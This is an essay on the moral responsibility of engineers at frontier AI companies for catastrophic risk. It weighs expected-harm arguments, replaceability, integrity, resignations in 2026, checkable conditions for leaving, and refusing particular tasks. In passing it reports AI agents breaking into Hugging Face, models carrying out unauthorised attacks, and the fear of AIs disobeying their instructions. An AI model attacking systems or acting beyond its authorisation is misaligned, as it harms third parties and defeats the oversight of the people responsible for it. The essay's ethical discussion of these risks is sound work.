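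Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that someone who probably makes no difference may still have a small chance of making a large one. His example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. The first 24 customers change nothing, but when the 25th buys a chicken, the butcher orders another crate and the farm kills 25 more. No customer knows where she comes in the sequence, so each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, or an expected one death per purchase. More generally, if *n* people act, causing a total harm *B* and a total benefit *g*, each act has an expected value of (*g* − *B*)/*n*, which is negative whenever the harm outweighs the benefit.

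A company's schedule might work similarly. Suppose a release slips by a week for every fifty people who leave. Most departures delay nothing, but each has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a week's delay, so the expected delay from each is a little over three hours.

Kagan explicitly rejects the proportional method, although he also divides the harm by *n*. He argues that belonging to a group that causes harm does not show that one's own act had any bad results. In Kagan's example, the expected harm equals the average only because the butcher's orders closely follow sales.

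Other philosophers doubt that the reply from expected consequences works in real cases. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that if a supply chain barely responds to small changes in sales, the chance that one purchase triggers an order may be so small that the shopper's enjoyment of the meal outweighs the expected harm. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, thinks the reply also has problems when applied to emissions. As Barry and Øverland point out, emissions have no counterpart to the butcher who counts sales and places orders, and total emissions may far exceed the amount needed for a given harm.

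AI companies have slack of this kind too. If recruiters have a queue of good applicants, or if the supply of chips limits the pace of the work, one resignation is less likely to delay anything than the average suggests, so the estimate of 82 is too high. The engineer's share still isn't zero unless they can rule out ever being the person whose absence matters. With so many lives at stake, even a very small chance matters, and Parfit includes ignoring such chances among his *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*.

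Kagan admits that his argument does not work when each act makes an imperceptible difference. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person, where the victim can never feel the effect of a single switch. Parfit thought that imperceptible effects matter morally. Shrader-Frechette (1987), writing with the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters in mind, agreed but found his three main arguments highly questionable. The engineer can mostly set this puzzle aside, because extinction is a perceptible harm. If there is a catastrophe, something will have made the difference between its happening and not happening, even if nobody could ever find out what.

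### When the harm would happen anyway

The objection is harder to answer if several companies are close to building the same dangerous system and any one of them would be enough to cause the catastrophe. The harm is then overdetermined, meaning that more people contribute than are needed to cause it. The engineer might know that her leaving would change nothing, so neither she nor her critics could appeal to a small chance that it would.

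Parfit discusses two men who shoot someone at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither man made a difference, yet it is absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. In 1984 Parfit explained this by saying that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. But by 1988 he had changed his mind. "I now believe that the mistake was mine," he wrote in the draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), where he argues that we never need to appeal to what we do together. He now thought that each person should decide how to act by looking at the expected results of his or her own act. This view gives the engineer little excuse in practice, because hardly anyone can be certain that a catastrophe is coming regardless.

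Barry and Øverland think she has a reason to refrain even if she is certain. They imagine a man called Robinson who lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people, including Tom, each shovel a load of garden waste into the lake. The water covers the island and Robinson drowns, though forty loads would have been enough. If Tom is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence, he has 40 chances in 51, or about 78%, of being one of the people who drown Robinson. Barry and Øverland think the strength of Tom's reason to keep his waste out of the lake depends on that probability and on how bad the outcome is, and that he has no such reason if he arrives after the island has gone under.

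This is one way to make sense of the 20% in the worked example. If five companies are equally likely to build the fatal system first, an employee of one of them has a 1 in 5 chance of working for the company that causes the catastrophe. That chance stays the same even though the other four could build the system instead, but it falls as more companies join the race.

Barry and Øverland think Tom's reason not to add his load is weaker than it would be if Robinson's life depended on him. Since Robinson will drown anyway, Tom may add his load if that is the only way to save another person's life. If his load would make the difference, he may not add it even for that. But he should not add it just to help a friend tidy her garden, even though Robinson will drown anyway. An engineer who is sure that the catastrophe will happen even without her could therefore justify staying more easily than one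 who isn't, though she would need a better reason than liking the work.

They also doubt that being one of many reduces a person's responsibility. They think that if it took all 51 loads to drown Robinson, and everyone knew this, each person might be as much to blame as someone who drowned him alone. That makes dividing by 5,000 harder to justify. But the argument depends on each person being necessary, and hardly any of the 5,000 employees are.

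Julia Nefsky denies that a person has to make a difference in order to help. Nefsky (2016), *Featured Philosop-her*, discusses a woman who sees her vote for Clinton as real progress towards a Clinton victory, without supposing that it will decide the election. Nefsky thinks the woman gets something important right. According to Nefsky's paper *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), an act can help to bring about an outcome if the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act in that way, and might still happen partly because enough of them do.

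Frontier AI work seems to meet both conditions. A catastrophe may be avoided because too few skilled people are willing to build the systems that would cause it, or it may happen because enough of them are. For Nefsky, the strength of a person's reason to hold back depends on how bad the outcome is, how large her causal contribution could be, and how unsettled the outcome still is. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not has more reason to hold back than somebody who thinks it is almost inevitable.

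In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo questions whether anyone has a reason to help if everything would have gone the same way without the help. It is hard to see what that reason would be. Nefsky's account also doesn't give the engineer a number for the table. Kagan's reply is probably the most useful one for AI, since almost every contributor has some small chance of making a difference. Barry and Øverland's reply is the best fallback for someone who is convinced that she has no such chance.

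### When AI writes most of the code

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026) reports that in four years, AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An engineer now directs far more output than she used to, so her proportional share of the risk rises. But the difference she makes to the risk falls, because someone else with the same tools can take over from her more easily, and more of her work would go on without her.

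Suppose the company in the example does the same work with 1,000 people instead of 5,000. Each employee's proportional share rises from 32,800 to 164,000 expected deaths. Her marginal figure rises from 1,640 to 8,200 before adjustment for replacement. If others would do 99% of her work after she left, instead of 95%, her adjusted marginal figure stays at 82. The proportional figure is then 2,000 times the adjusted marginal one, up from 400, although the company's work has not changed.

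Even when an AI system did most of the work, it makes more sense to assign its output to the people who chose to use it and told it what to do than to give the system a share of its own. The system can't resign, apologise or pay, and giving it a share would shrink everyone else's. An engineer who builds the coding tools has a part in everything her colleagues produce with them.

Automation doesn't make everyone easier to replace. As AI takes over the writing of code, people may be left mostly with decisions that require judgement, such as which experiments to run or whether a model is safe to release. If others would take over only 80% of the work of someone who makes those decisions, her marginal figure in the smaller company is 1,640 rather than 82. An engineer can get a rough idea of how replaceable she is from what happened the last time she was away for a month.

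### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Nearly every number in an employee's estimate is a guess, but *Applying the contribution principle* (Barry 2005) argues that people can owe something before anyone proves that they contributed to a harm. Barry discusses severe deprivation in other countries and the people who may have helped to cause it. Courts demand a high standard of proof because holding an innocent person liable is a serious wrong. Barry thinks that mistake is less morally worrying when the question is who should help people in desperate need. He would rather err in favour of the victims, and he asks even those who merely suspect that they contributed substantially to do something about it.

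Whether 82 expected deaths is substantial depends on the comparison. It is a ten-millionth of the whole threat, but far more deaths than a careful driver can expect to cause in a lifetime, and most people would think it very serious to contribute to anything that killed 82 people. Barry's argument seems strong enough to require an employee to find out what her work is for and to make some modest sacrifices. It is a weaker reason for her to ruin herself, because being wrong about her would then do much more harm.

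Erring in favour of the victims is harder if the engineer can't tell whether her company raises or lowers the risk, since resigning could then be the more dangerous choice. Parfit describes a similar case, in which ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and the water is rising. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other, while closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine of them wherever they are. Parfit thinks one ought to close the third gate, even though one of the other two would save all ten. The engineer can likewise look for actions that reduce the danger whether or not her employer does good overall, such as making sure that nobody skips a safety test.

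## Leaving the work or staying in it

The engineer can object to a skipped safety test only while she works at the company, so she must also decide whether to stay. People with very similar fears about AI have made different choices. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a charitable funder to join Anthropic, although he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's whole future in double digits. Ten months later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because of the same danger.

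Their different jobs explain part of the disagreement. Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should think and behave. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes the models more capable.

### What the job adds to the risk

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last heavily revised in August 2024) is a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours for people who want to reduce the risk from AI. It says that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies mainly speed up the development of powerful AI, leaving everyone less time to prepare. It advises against making models more capable, and against marketing, sales, fundraising, recruitment and operations, unless the person has great trust in the company's leaders. It makes exceptions for safety research, governance, work on the company's own safety rules, and security work that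 stops thieves from stealing the models, because these jobs can reduce the risk even at a company that increases it overall.

The engineer who restarts training runs is on the wrong side of this line. In 2024 80,000 Hours thought that building bigger models sped up the field the most, and that later work such as fine-tuning and applications did so less. That ranking may be out of date. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its next generation. If so, an engineer who improves a coding assistant could be speeding up the field as much as anyone in pretraining.

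Safety jobs can also add to the risk. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models easier to control. It also made chatbots much more useful, which attracted more money and users. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces the risk on balance, but says people disagree sharply about which research does.

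Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own job. Most of the danger he fears comes from AIs that disobey their instructions, and better instructions can't prevent that. He took the job anyway, partly because an AI that follows badly written instructions could also be catastrophic, and partly because he expects such instructions to matter in ways nobody has foreseen.

The charity's advice is for people choosing a career in order to reduce AI risk, so it asks more than most contributors owe. An office manager who could easily find similar work elsewhere has a reason to look for it. If she would struggle to find any, her part in the threat seems too small to require her to leave.

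### "Someone else will do it"

Coxon ended his resignation thread by asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" (reprinted in Revkin 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). Philosophers have a standard example for this excuse, from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons.

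George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would push the research along faster. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would tell George to accept.

An AI engineer, unlike George, rarely knows who would replace her. If her replacement would do exactly the same work, neither leaving nor staying prevents any harm. Being replaceable therefore takes away a reason to leave but doesn't give her a reason to stay. To have one, she needs some evidence that her replacement would be worse, for example that he would restart a training run she would have stopped.

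80,000 Hours doubts that being replaceable removes a worker's reason to leave. A company that offers someone a job probably thinks she will do it better than the runner-up, which is bad if the job is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that companies are short of good people, so one more recruit means more work gets done.

Suppose an engineer turns down a harmful job and the runner-up who takes it is 10% less productive. Her refusal immediately removes a tenth of the harm she would have done in that job. If the runner-up comes from a rival company, the rival must fill his post, probably with somebody a little less productive still. Across the industry, her refusal may remove much more than a tenth of one person's work.

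Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, disagrees about the facts. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, tells safety-minded employees to quit, but expects that almost nothing would change at the companies if they did. One reader asked why salaries were so high if these people weren't helping. Another suggested that they might help the company make money without making it any safer. Both could be right, in which case their departure would hurt the company but do the public very little harm.

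Safety researchers often forget that the argument from replaceability applies to them too. If the company would hire an equally good replacement, a safety researcher does little good by staying.

### Taking part in work one thinks is wrong

Williams did not think the utilitarian answer settled what George should do. It makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what George does himself, whereas Williams thought each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. He also thought it absurd to expect a man to abandon the convictions he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make that efficient. 80,000 Hours makes a simpler version of the point, that according to common sense people have a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves even if it will get done anyway.

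One reason for the engineer to leave is the effect that leaving would have on the outcome, and another is that by staying she takes part in the work. New facts affect these reasons differently. If she learns that a reckless successor would replace her, the first reason weakens, but she is still taking part in the same work. If everyone the work endangers agreed to the risk, she would have much less reason to object to taking part, even if the chance of disaster stayed the same.

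Williams thought that integrity could be outweighed. In his companion example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, and offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it. Jim can see the nineteen people he would save, and the captain has told him exactly what will happen. Very few engineers have evidence like that about what their staying prevents, which weakens the argument of an engineer who says that her case is like Jim's, with far more lives at stake.

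George also objects to the weapons themselves, while most people at AI companies object, if at all, to the pace and conditions of the work. Carlsmith comes closer to George than most. He thinks that no private company should be able to impose this risk on everyone alive, that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that AI's benefits don't currently justify the danger. In his view, only the possibility that someone else would build superintelligence instead could justify trying to build it.

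He still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. His decision doesn't depend on this, because he thinks he could rightly work there even if the company did more harm than good, as long as his own work did good.

Carlsmith's position is consistent. A doctor can believe that her country should not imprison drug users and still treat them in prison. But the doctor doesn't lock anybody up, while a pretraining researcher who shares Carlsmith's opinions spends her days doing what she thinks no company should be allowed to do. His reasoning supports his own choice of job much better than it would support the researcher's.

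Carlsmith points out that governments and companies could in principle end the race by agreeing on restraint and enforcing it. A person who works on AI because a rival would otherwise do it should want the rival to stop as well, so she should support this even if it would cost her employer a fortune. Carlsmith supports such an agreement and hopes to do his part. An engineer who votes, lobbies or argues against restraint can't use the race as her excuse.

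### What she can change from inside

Staff at these companies get the newest models, a lot of computing power, unpublished information and good collaborators. Bengio concedes this advantage in his letter of October 2026, but thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

Elmore thinks it made some sense to join when the companies were small and a few people could still set their standards. Now, she says, one recruit can't change a company of a thousand people with duties to its investors, and all the influence goes from the company to the recruit. She worries even more that people who work at the companies, hope to work there, or have friends who do will stop talking about the danger. A commenter named Jason added that nearly everyone believes they influence others more than others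 influence them, which can't be true of everyone. It can be true of a few people, but probably not of a junior engineer with hundreds of colleagues.

Others in the same discussion thought Elmore had overstated her case. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that working at a frontier company can give people expertise and a platform for talking about the risk. The July 2026 open letter by AI company staff supports him, since the signatories got attention because they worked at those companies. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures the day after the letter appeared, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

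But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is quite easy, and most signatories presumably went back to the same work. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many of his colleagues had accepted the race and thought the best they could do was to make their own work as safe as possible. Someone who stays on these terms isn't changing the company. If the engineer says she is staying to influence it, she should be able to name a decision that went differently because of her. 80,000 Hours advises people to think of influence as a bonus, not as a big reason for taking a job.

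### What leaving tells other people

The physicist Joseph Rotblat went to Los Alamos in 1944 to work on the atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he asked to leave. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls that security officers suspected him of wanting to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard instead that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. The United States tested the bomb about seven months later.

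In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel that paid him $1,000 a day to advise the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He published a set of short essays arguing that nobody could ever trust the shield's software, because nobody could test it under the conditions of a real attack. He did not object to military work as such.

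Some of Parnas's colleagues told him that resigning would not stop the programme. He answered that not littering doesn't clean up the streets either, but that there would be no programme if every expert who knew the shield couldn't work refused to help. This is a good reason to refuse if enough experts might follow, but it is a poor guide to whether they will, and the panel finished its report without him. The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, but the shield's cost and the end of the Cold War may explain that better than any resignation.

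Nobody learned anything from Rotblat's departure at the time, whereas Parnas gave outsiders an argument they could check without trusting him. Rotblat had more influence later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Coxon's thread was closer to Parnas's resignation than to Rotblat's, though it contained less that a stranger could check. He was credible partly because he gave up equity to leave, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his Anthropic shares, and Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he was two months from receiving his first stock options.

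Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier. He had planned to explain why later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to do it at once. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may be taking part in enormous harm if they continue. He thinks the public will not back restraint while it cannot see what the companies are doing.

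Staying also sends a signal. Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic would lead people to trust the company more than he does, so he published his reservations at length. Since few employees do this, outsiders will probably assume that an engineer who stays and says nothing is content.

### What the 2026 resignations changed

Public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Coxon's post, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, say that company chief executives also contributed by calling for a slowdown. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the post within five days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Sharma was one of several safety researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic that month, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*.

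paddo thinks Coxon reached so many more people because colleagues who still worked at Anthropic confirmed what he wrote. Hubinger did so, and so did Samuel Marks, another team leader there, who added that the more senior the employee, the more worried he or she tends to be. If this explanation is right, some of the credit belongs to people who stayed. But the timing also helped. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, less than two months earlier, and a newspaper had an exclusive interview ready minutes before the thread appeared.

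It is harder to tell whether the resignations changed what the companies do. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his call for slower progress, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But the two reasons he gave for slowing down were the speed at which AI is helping to build AI and the Hugging Face attack. He also stopped well short of Coxon's suggestion that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

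Some of the changes came before the resignations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised attacks, partly in response to staff concerns like those in the July letter. Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting his bill for a pause. Anthropic delayed pretraining after the resignations, but Amodei, whom StanislavKrym quotes, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted more time to improve security and alignment.

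Amodei is not impartial about his own motives, and a chief executive has little reason to credit someone who quit. Public alarm may well have made the delay easier to justify to investors, but nobody outside the company can show that it did.

The same problem arises at OpenAI. David Robinson, who led transparency work on its safety team, quit in October and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company was not taking enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his proposal that AI companies learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. In the same week it cancelled the launch of a new model that had failed its own safety tests, and that failure is enough to explain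 the cancellation without his resignation.

None of these departures seems to have slowed a company through the loss of a worker, which is unsurprising given how little one person contributes. Any effect they had came from what people said as they left. A quiet resignation will therefore probably matter very little, and an engineer who speaks out when she resigns is more likely to get an audience like Sharma's than one like Coxon's.

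### Where she would go

Benton left to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks from AI systems. He wants to show that outsiders can check what AI companies do, so that the companies have more reason to be careful. Anthropic has since begun to work with evaluators who have access much like an employee's, and Amodei named METR as an example. If such arrangements spread, people who now stay at the companies for the access could get some of it without taking a company salary.

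Bengio offers another place to work. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and says that the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He writes that it lacks time and people. His letter is therefore partly a job advertisement, although he has nothing obvious to gain from it except more help with work he believes in.

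80,000 Hours also suggests working at the AI institutes of the US and British governments, think tanks, university groups, and firms that build useful products without advancing the frontier of AI. It discloses a conflict of interest of its own, since a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Most of Carlsmith's uncertainty was about whether he could do more good somewhere else. He also accepts the criticism that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety, and that he was making this worse. Someone with other good offers should take that seriously, particularly if a government institute would struggle to find anyone else with her skills.

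But she doesn't need a job in AI safety to leave. If she leaves because her current work is harmful, a job writing software for a hospital is a good alternative. Her new job needs to help reduce the risk only if she is leaving to reduce it more from elsewhere.

### How people talk themselves into staying

In January, Fortune (2026) reported Bengio's explanation of why leaders who share his fears keep building AI. He attributed it to what psychologists call motivated cognition, in which people don't even allow themselves thoughts that threaten who they believe they are. He was also describing his own past, when he told himself that the danger was remote and that other people would fix it in time.

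Money makes this worse. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", because pay at AI companies is very high and often rewards people for staying longer. In September, according to Nolan, Anthropic was hoping to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. An employee whose house depends on that price will struggle to judge fairly whether the company is reckless. Coxon left without his shares, and Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to lose his at OpenAI in 2024, but employees would be unwise to assume they would do the same.

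Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith planned to live so that he could afford to leave, and could afford to see Anthropic's shares and the rest of the AI industry lose value. Jason, in the discussion of Elmore's post, also suggested saving most of an AI company salary and keeping enough friends outside the company that leaving would not mean losing them all. These precautions are a small burden, and they work best when taken early, before the engineer has made commitments such as buying a house.

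People can also talk themselves into leaving. Someone who is exhausted or was passed over for promotion may adopt a moral objection because it justifies quitting, and resigning can win her admiration from people whose opinion she values. It might help her to ask whether she would still leave if, like Rotblat, she had to keep her reason secret. To test her reasons for staying, she could ask whether she would stay on an ordinary engineer's pay.

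Rotblat's account shows how people's reasons for staying can change almost without their noticing. Other scientists had come to Los Alamos because they feared a German bomb. When he talked to them about stopping, the reason they most often gave for continuing was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others said it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and that they would deal with the consequences once there was peace. Some agreed with Rotblat but worried about their careers.

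These reasons were not all bad, since the war with Japan was terrible. But the scientists adopted them just when their original reason disappeared, which is when people are least able to judge such reasons. Much the same is true of an AI engineer who said in 2024 that she would leave if models began attacking other companies' systems, and who now says she would leave only if somebody got hurt.

### A condition that someone else can check

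Amodei says that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and would stop if it no longer believed this. He is probably sincere, but nobody else can tell whether that has happened, because it depends on the beliefs of the people with the most to lose by changing their minds. Lifland already thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement.

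Carlsmith has a similar condition for leaving. He hopes to admit his mistake and leave if he concludes that joining was wrong, which only he can judge. He also says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing in public about as much as he wants to. This condition is better because other people can at least see how much he publishes.

Jason proposed that people who join an AI company should publicly commit to "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider leaving, and "red lines", at which they would leave. To be useful, each line must specify a deadline and an event that a stranger could recognise. Another person's lines might reasonably be stricter or looser than the examples below.

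| Vague condition | Condition that someone can check |
| --- | --- |
| I'll leave if the company stops caring about safety | I'll give notice if it releases a model that failed one of its own safety tests and publishes no explanation within 30 days |
| I'll leave if I'm not making a difference | I'll look for another job if, by 1 June, I can't describe to a friend one decision that changed because of me |
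| I'll leave if I can't speak freely | I'll give notice if the company twice refuses to let me publish an article on AI risk that contains no confidential information |
| I'll leave if my job becomes harmful | I'll give notice if my manager moves me to pretraining and won't move me back within three months |

OpenAI's cancelled launch would not have met the condition in the first row, because the company withheld the model that failed. An engineer who relied on that condition would have had some evidence that she was right to stay.

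The engineer should write the conditions down before she needs them and give a copy to someone who owns no shares in the company. That person, rather than the engineer, should decide whether a condition has been met. She may revise the list as she learns more, but revisions should not apply to events that have already happened. If the relevant events are confidential, she will have to choose others that the person can see from outside the company, even if they are less precise.

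A strict rule could remove the most careful people just after a failed test or a serious incident, when the company most needs them. A yellow line partly avoids this, because it can oblige her to make a specific demand first and to leave only if the company has not met it by a fixed date. Some changes are too gradual to cross any line, such as a safety team losing one person every few months. To catch these, she needs to review with her friend on a regular date, perhaps twice a year, what has changed since she took the job and whether she would accept it today.

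## Refusing particular tasks

An employee can stay at an AI company and refuse a particular task, such as starting a training run she thinks is premature. This is usually a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and she can refuse other tasks later. It makes less sense for someone who thinks the whole enterprise is wrong, because the rest of her work would still contribute to it.

### Conscientious objection in medicine and the armed forces

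Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 lets health workers refuse to take part in abortions, except when needed to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court heard the case of two Catholic midwives in Glasgow who coordinated a labour ward and objected to supervising the staff who cared for women having abortions. It ruled that the Act covers hands-on work, but not supervising or supporting the people who do it. The court also expected objectors to refer the patient to a colleague who doesn't share the objection.

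An AI engineer can borrow the court's idea that directness matters, but the duty to refer doesn't apply to her. A patient has a right to treatment and is harmed by a refusal that blocks it, but nobody outside the company has a right to a new model by a particular date. If the engineer refuses a task because it endangers people, she has no reason to help her manager find someone else to do it.

Military law gives less protection to people who object only to some tasks. In the United States, conscientious objectors must oppose war in any form. In 1971 the Supreme Court turned down men who objected only to the war in Vietnam, partly because it worried that officials could not fairly judge so many kinds of selective objection. The engineer's objection is selective too, and unlike a conscript she can quit, so her employer can reasonably ask why she doesn't.

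Some orders are bad enough that a person should refuse them whether or not anybody recognises her right to. A soldier must refuse to shoot prisoners, and nobody expects him to resign first. Very few tasks at an AI company are like that. An engineer who refuses any other task is asking her employer to tolerate the refusal, and the employer is more likely to do so if she refuses rarely and for good reasons.

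### Which tasks to refuse

Four questions can help her choose:

- How directly does the task add to the risk?
- Does it break one of the company's own safety commitments?
- Is her skill scarce enough that the work would be late or worse without her?
- Would refusing merely pass the task to a colleague?

Whether a task is wrong depends mostly on how directly it adds to the risk and whether it breaks one of the company's commitments. A refusal does more good if the contributor's skills are scarce and no colleague is willing to do the task. If a task adds directly to the risk and breaks a commitment, she should usually refuse even if a colleague will do it, since she is only asking the company to keep its word. If it breaks no commitment, her case for refusing is weaker and depends much more on whether her refusal would delay or change the work.

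| Task | Adds directly to the risk | Breaks a commitment | Scarce skill | Passes to a colleague | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launching a large training run before its safety tests are finished | Yes | If the company promised to test first | Sometimes | Within minutes | Refuse until the tests are done |
| Removing a safeguard to meet a release date | Yes | Usually | If she built it | Easily | Refuse |
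| Building tools that automate AI research | Yes, perhaps the most | Rarely | Often | Slowly | Refuse some features, or change jobs |
| Maintaining payroll software | No | No | No | Easily | Do it |

In the training-run case, the tests might be of a smaller model that the new one builds on. The engineer can offer to start the run once they are finished, which gives her manager an easy way to agree. Companies rewrite their promises, so she should check the current ones before accusing anyone of breaking them. The Straits Times reported in September that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. An engineer who joined because of such a pledge can still hold herself to it, but she can no longer say that the company is breaking its word.

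She should also find out why someone wants a safeguard removed. A filter that blocks nurses from asking about drug doses may be worth removing. If the only reason is to meet the release date, this is the clearest of the four tasks to refuse, since customers could misuse the model as soon as it is released. The person who built the filter may be the only one who knows what else depends on it, so her refusal could delay the company by several days.

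Tools that automate AI research are much harder to judge. They may add more to the risk than anything else in the table, but building them is company policy. 赵 reports in *Anthropic研究员因“失控”AI担忧辞职，安全隐忧蔓延顶级实验室* that on the day OpenAI announced its automated AI researcher had started work, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a globally coordinated slowdown. If building such tools is the engineer's whole job, refusing amounts to resigning. If it is one project among several, she can ask for another.

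Refusing a particular task may not achieve much. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), Maurice Chiodo's notes for a course he teaches at Cambridge, imagines a mathematician who refuses to help spy on journalists and agrees to work on suspected tax evaders instead. Her employer can then use her tools against the journalists without telling her. Similarly, an engineer who moves from research automation to a coding assistant for customers may find the research team using the assistant a month later. Refusing to build a specific feature, such as one that lets an AI system start large experiments without a person's approval, would be more useful.

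The payroll engineer would protect nobody by refusing to maintain payroll software. She would have something to refuse only if, for example, managers asked her to stop paying colleagues who had turned down work on safety grounds.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons policy

Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017, used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When Google employees learned in 2018 that their company was helping, thousands signed a petition against it and several resigned (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Press reports at the time put the numbers at about 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

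Most of these people petitioned rather than refused work. A smaller episode that year came closer to refusal. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had declined to build a security feature the company needed to win sensitive military contracts, and that managers had postponed it. So few people could delay the feature because building it required them in particular.

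Google's staff changed what the company did, and they may have delayed the Pentagon, but Project Maven continued after Google withdrew in 2019. Computer Weekly reports that the US military has used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war.

Google quietly took its weapons commitment off its website in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), which retells a BBC investigation, reports that the contract says the models are not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in October over such concerns, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Google says it reviews these contracts against its AI principles.

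More than 600 employees signed a letter against the 2026 agreement, but this time Google kept the contract. Current and former staff told *Fortune* that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. That is plausible, but Google also has far more reason to want government business now, and most of its rivals have signed similar contracts, which may matter as much.

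### Refusals over AI safety

In 2025 and 2026 many people at AI companies resigned or signed letters because they feared a catastrophe. Public examples of anyone refusing a particular task for that reason are very hard to find.

The nearest cases involve other concerns or other kinds of protest. Alex Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes fighting the Pentagon agreement from inside through persuasion, including over lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and in a direct message to the chief executive. He left after Google signed. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind in October over existing military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

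Also in October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" (ABC News 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). None of the three is known to have refused a task, but anyone thinking of refusing one will have noticed the firings.

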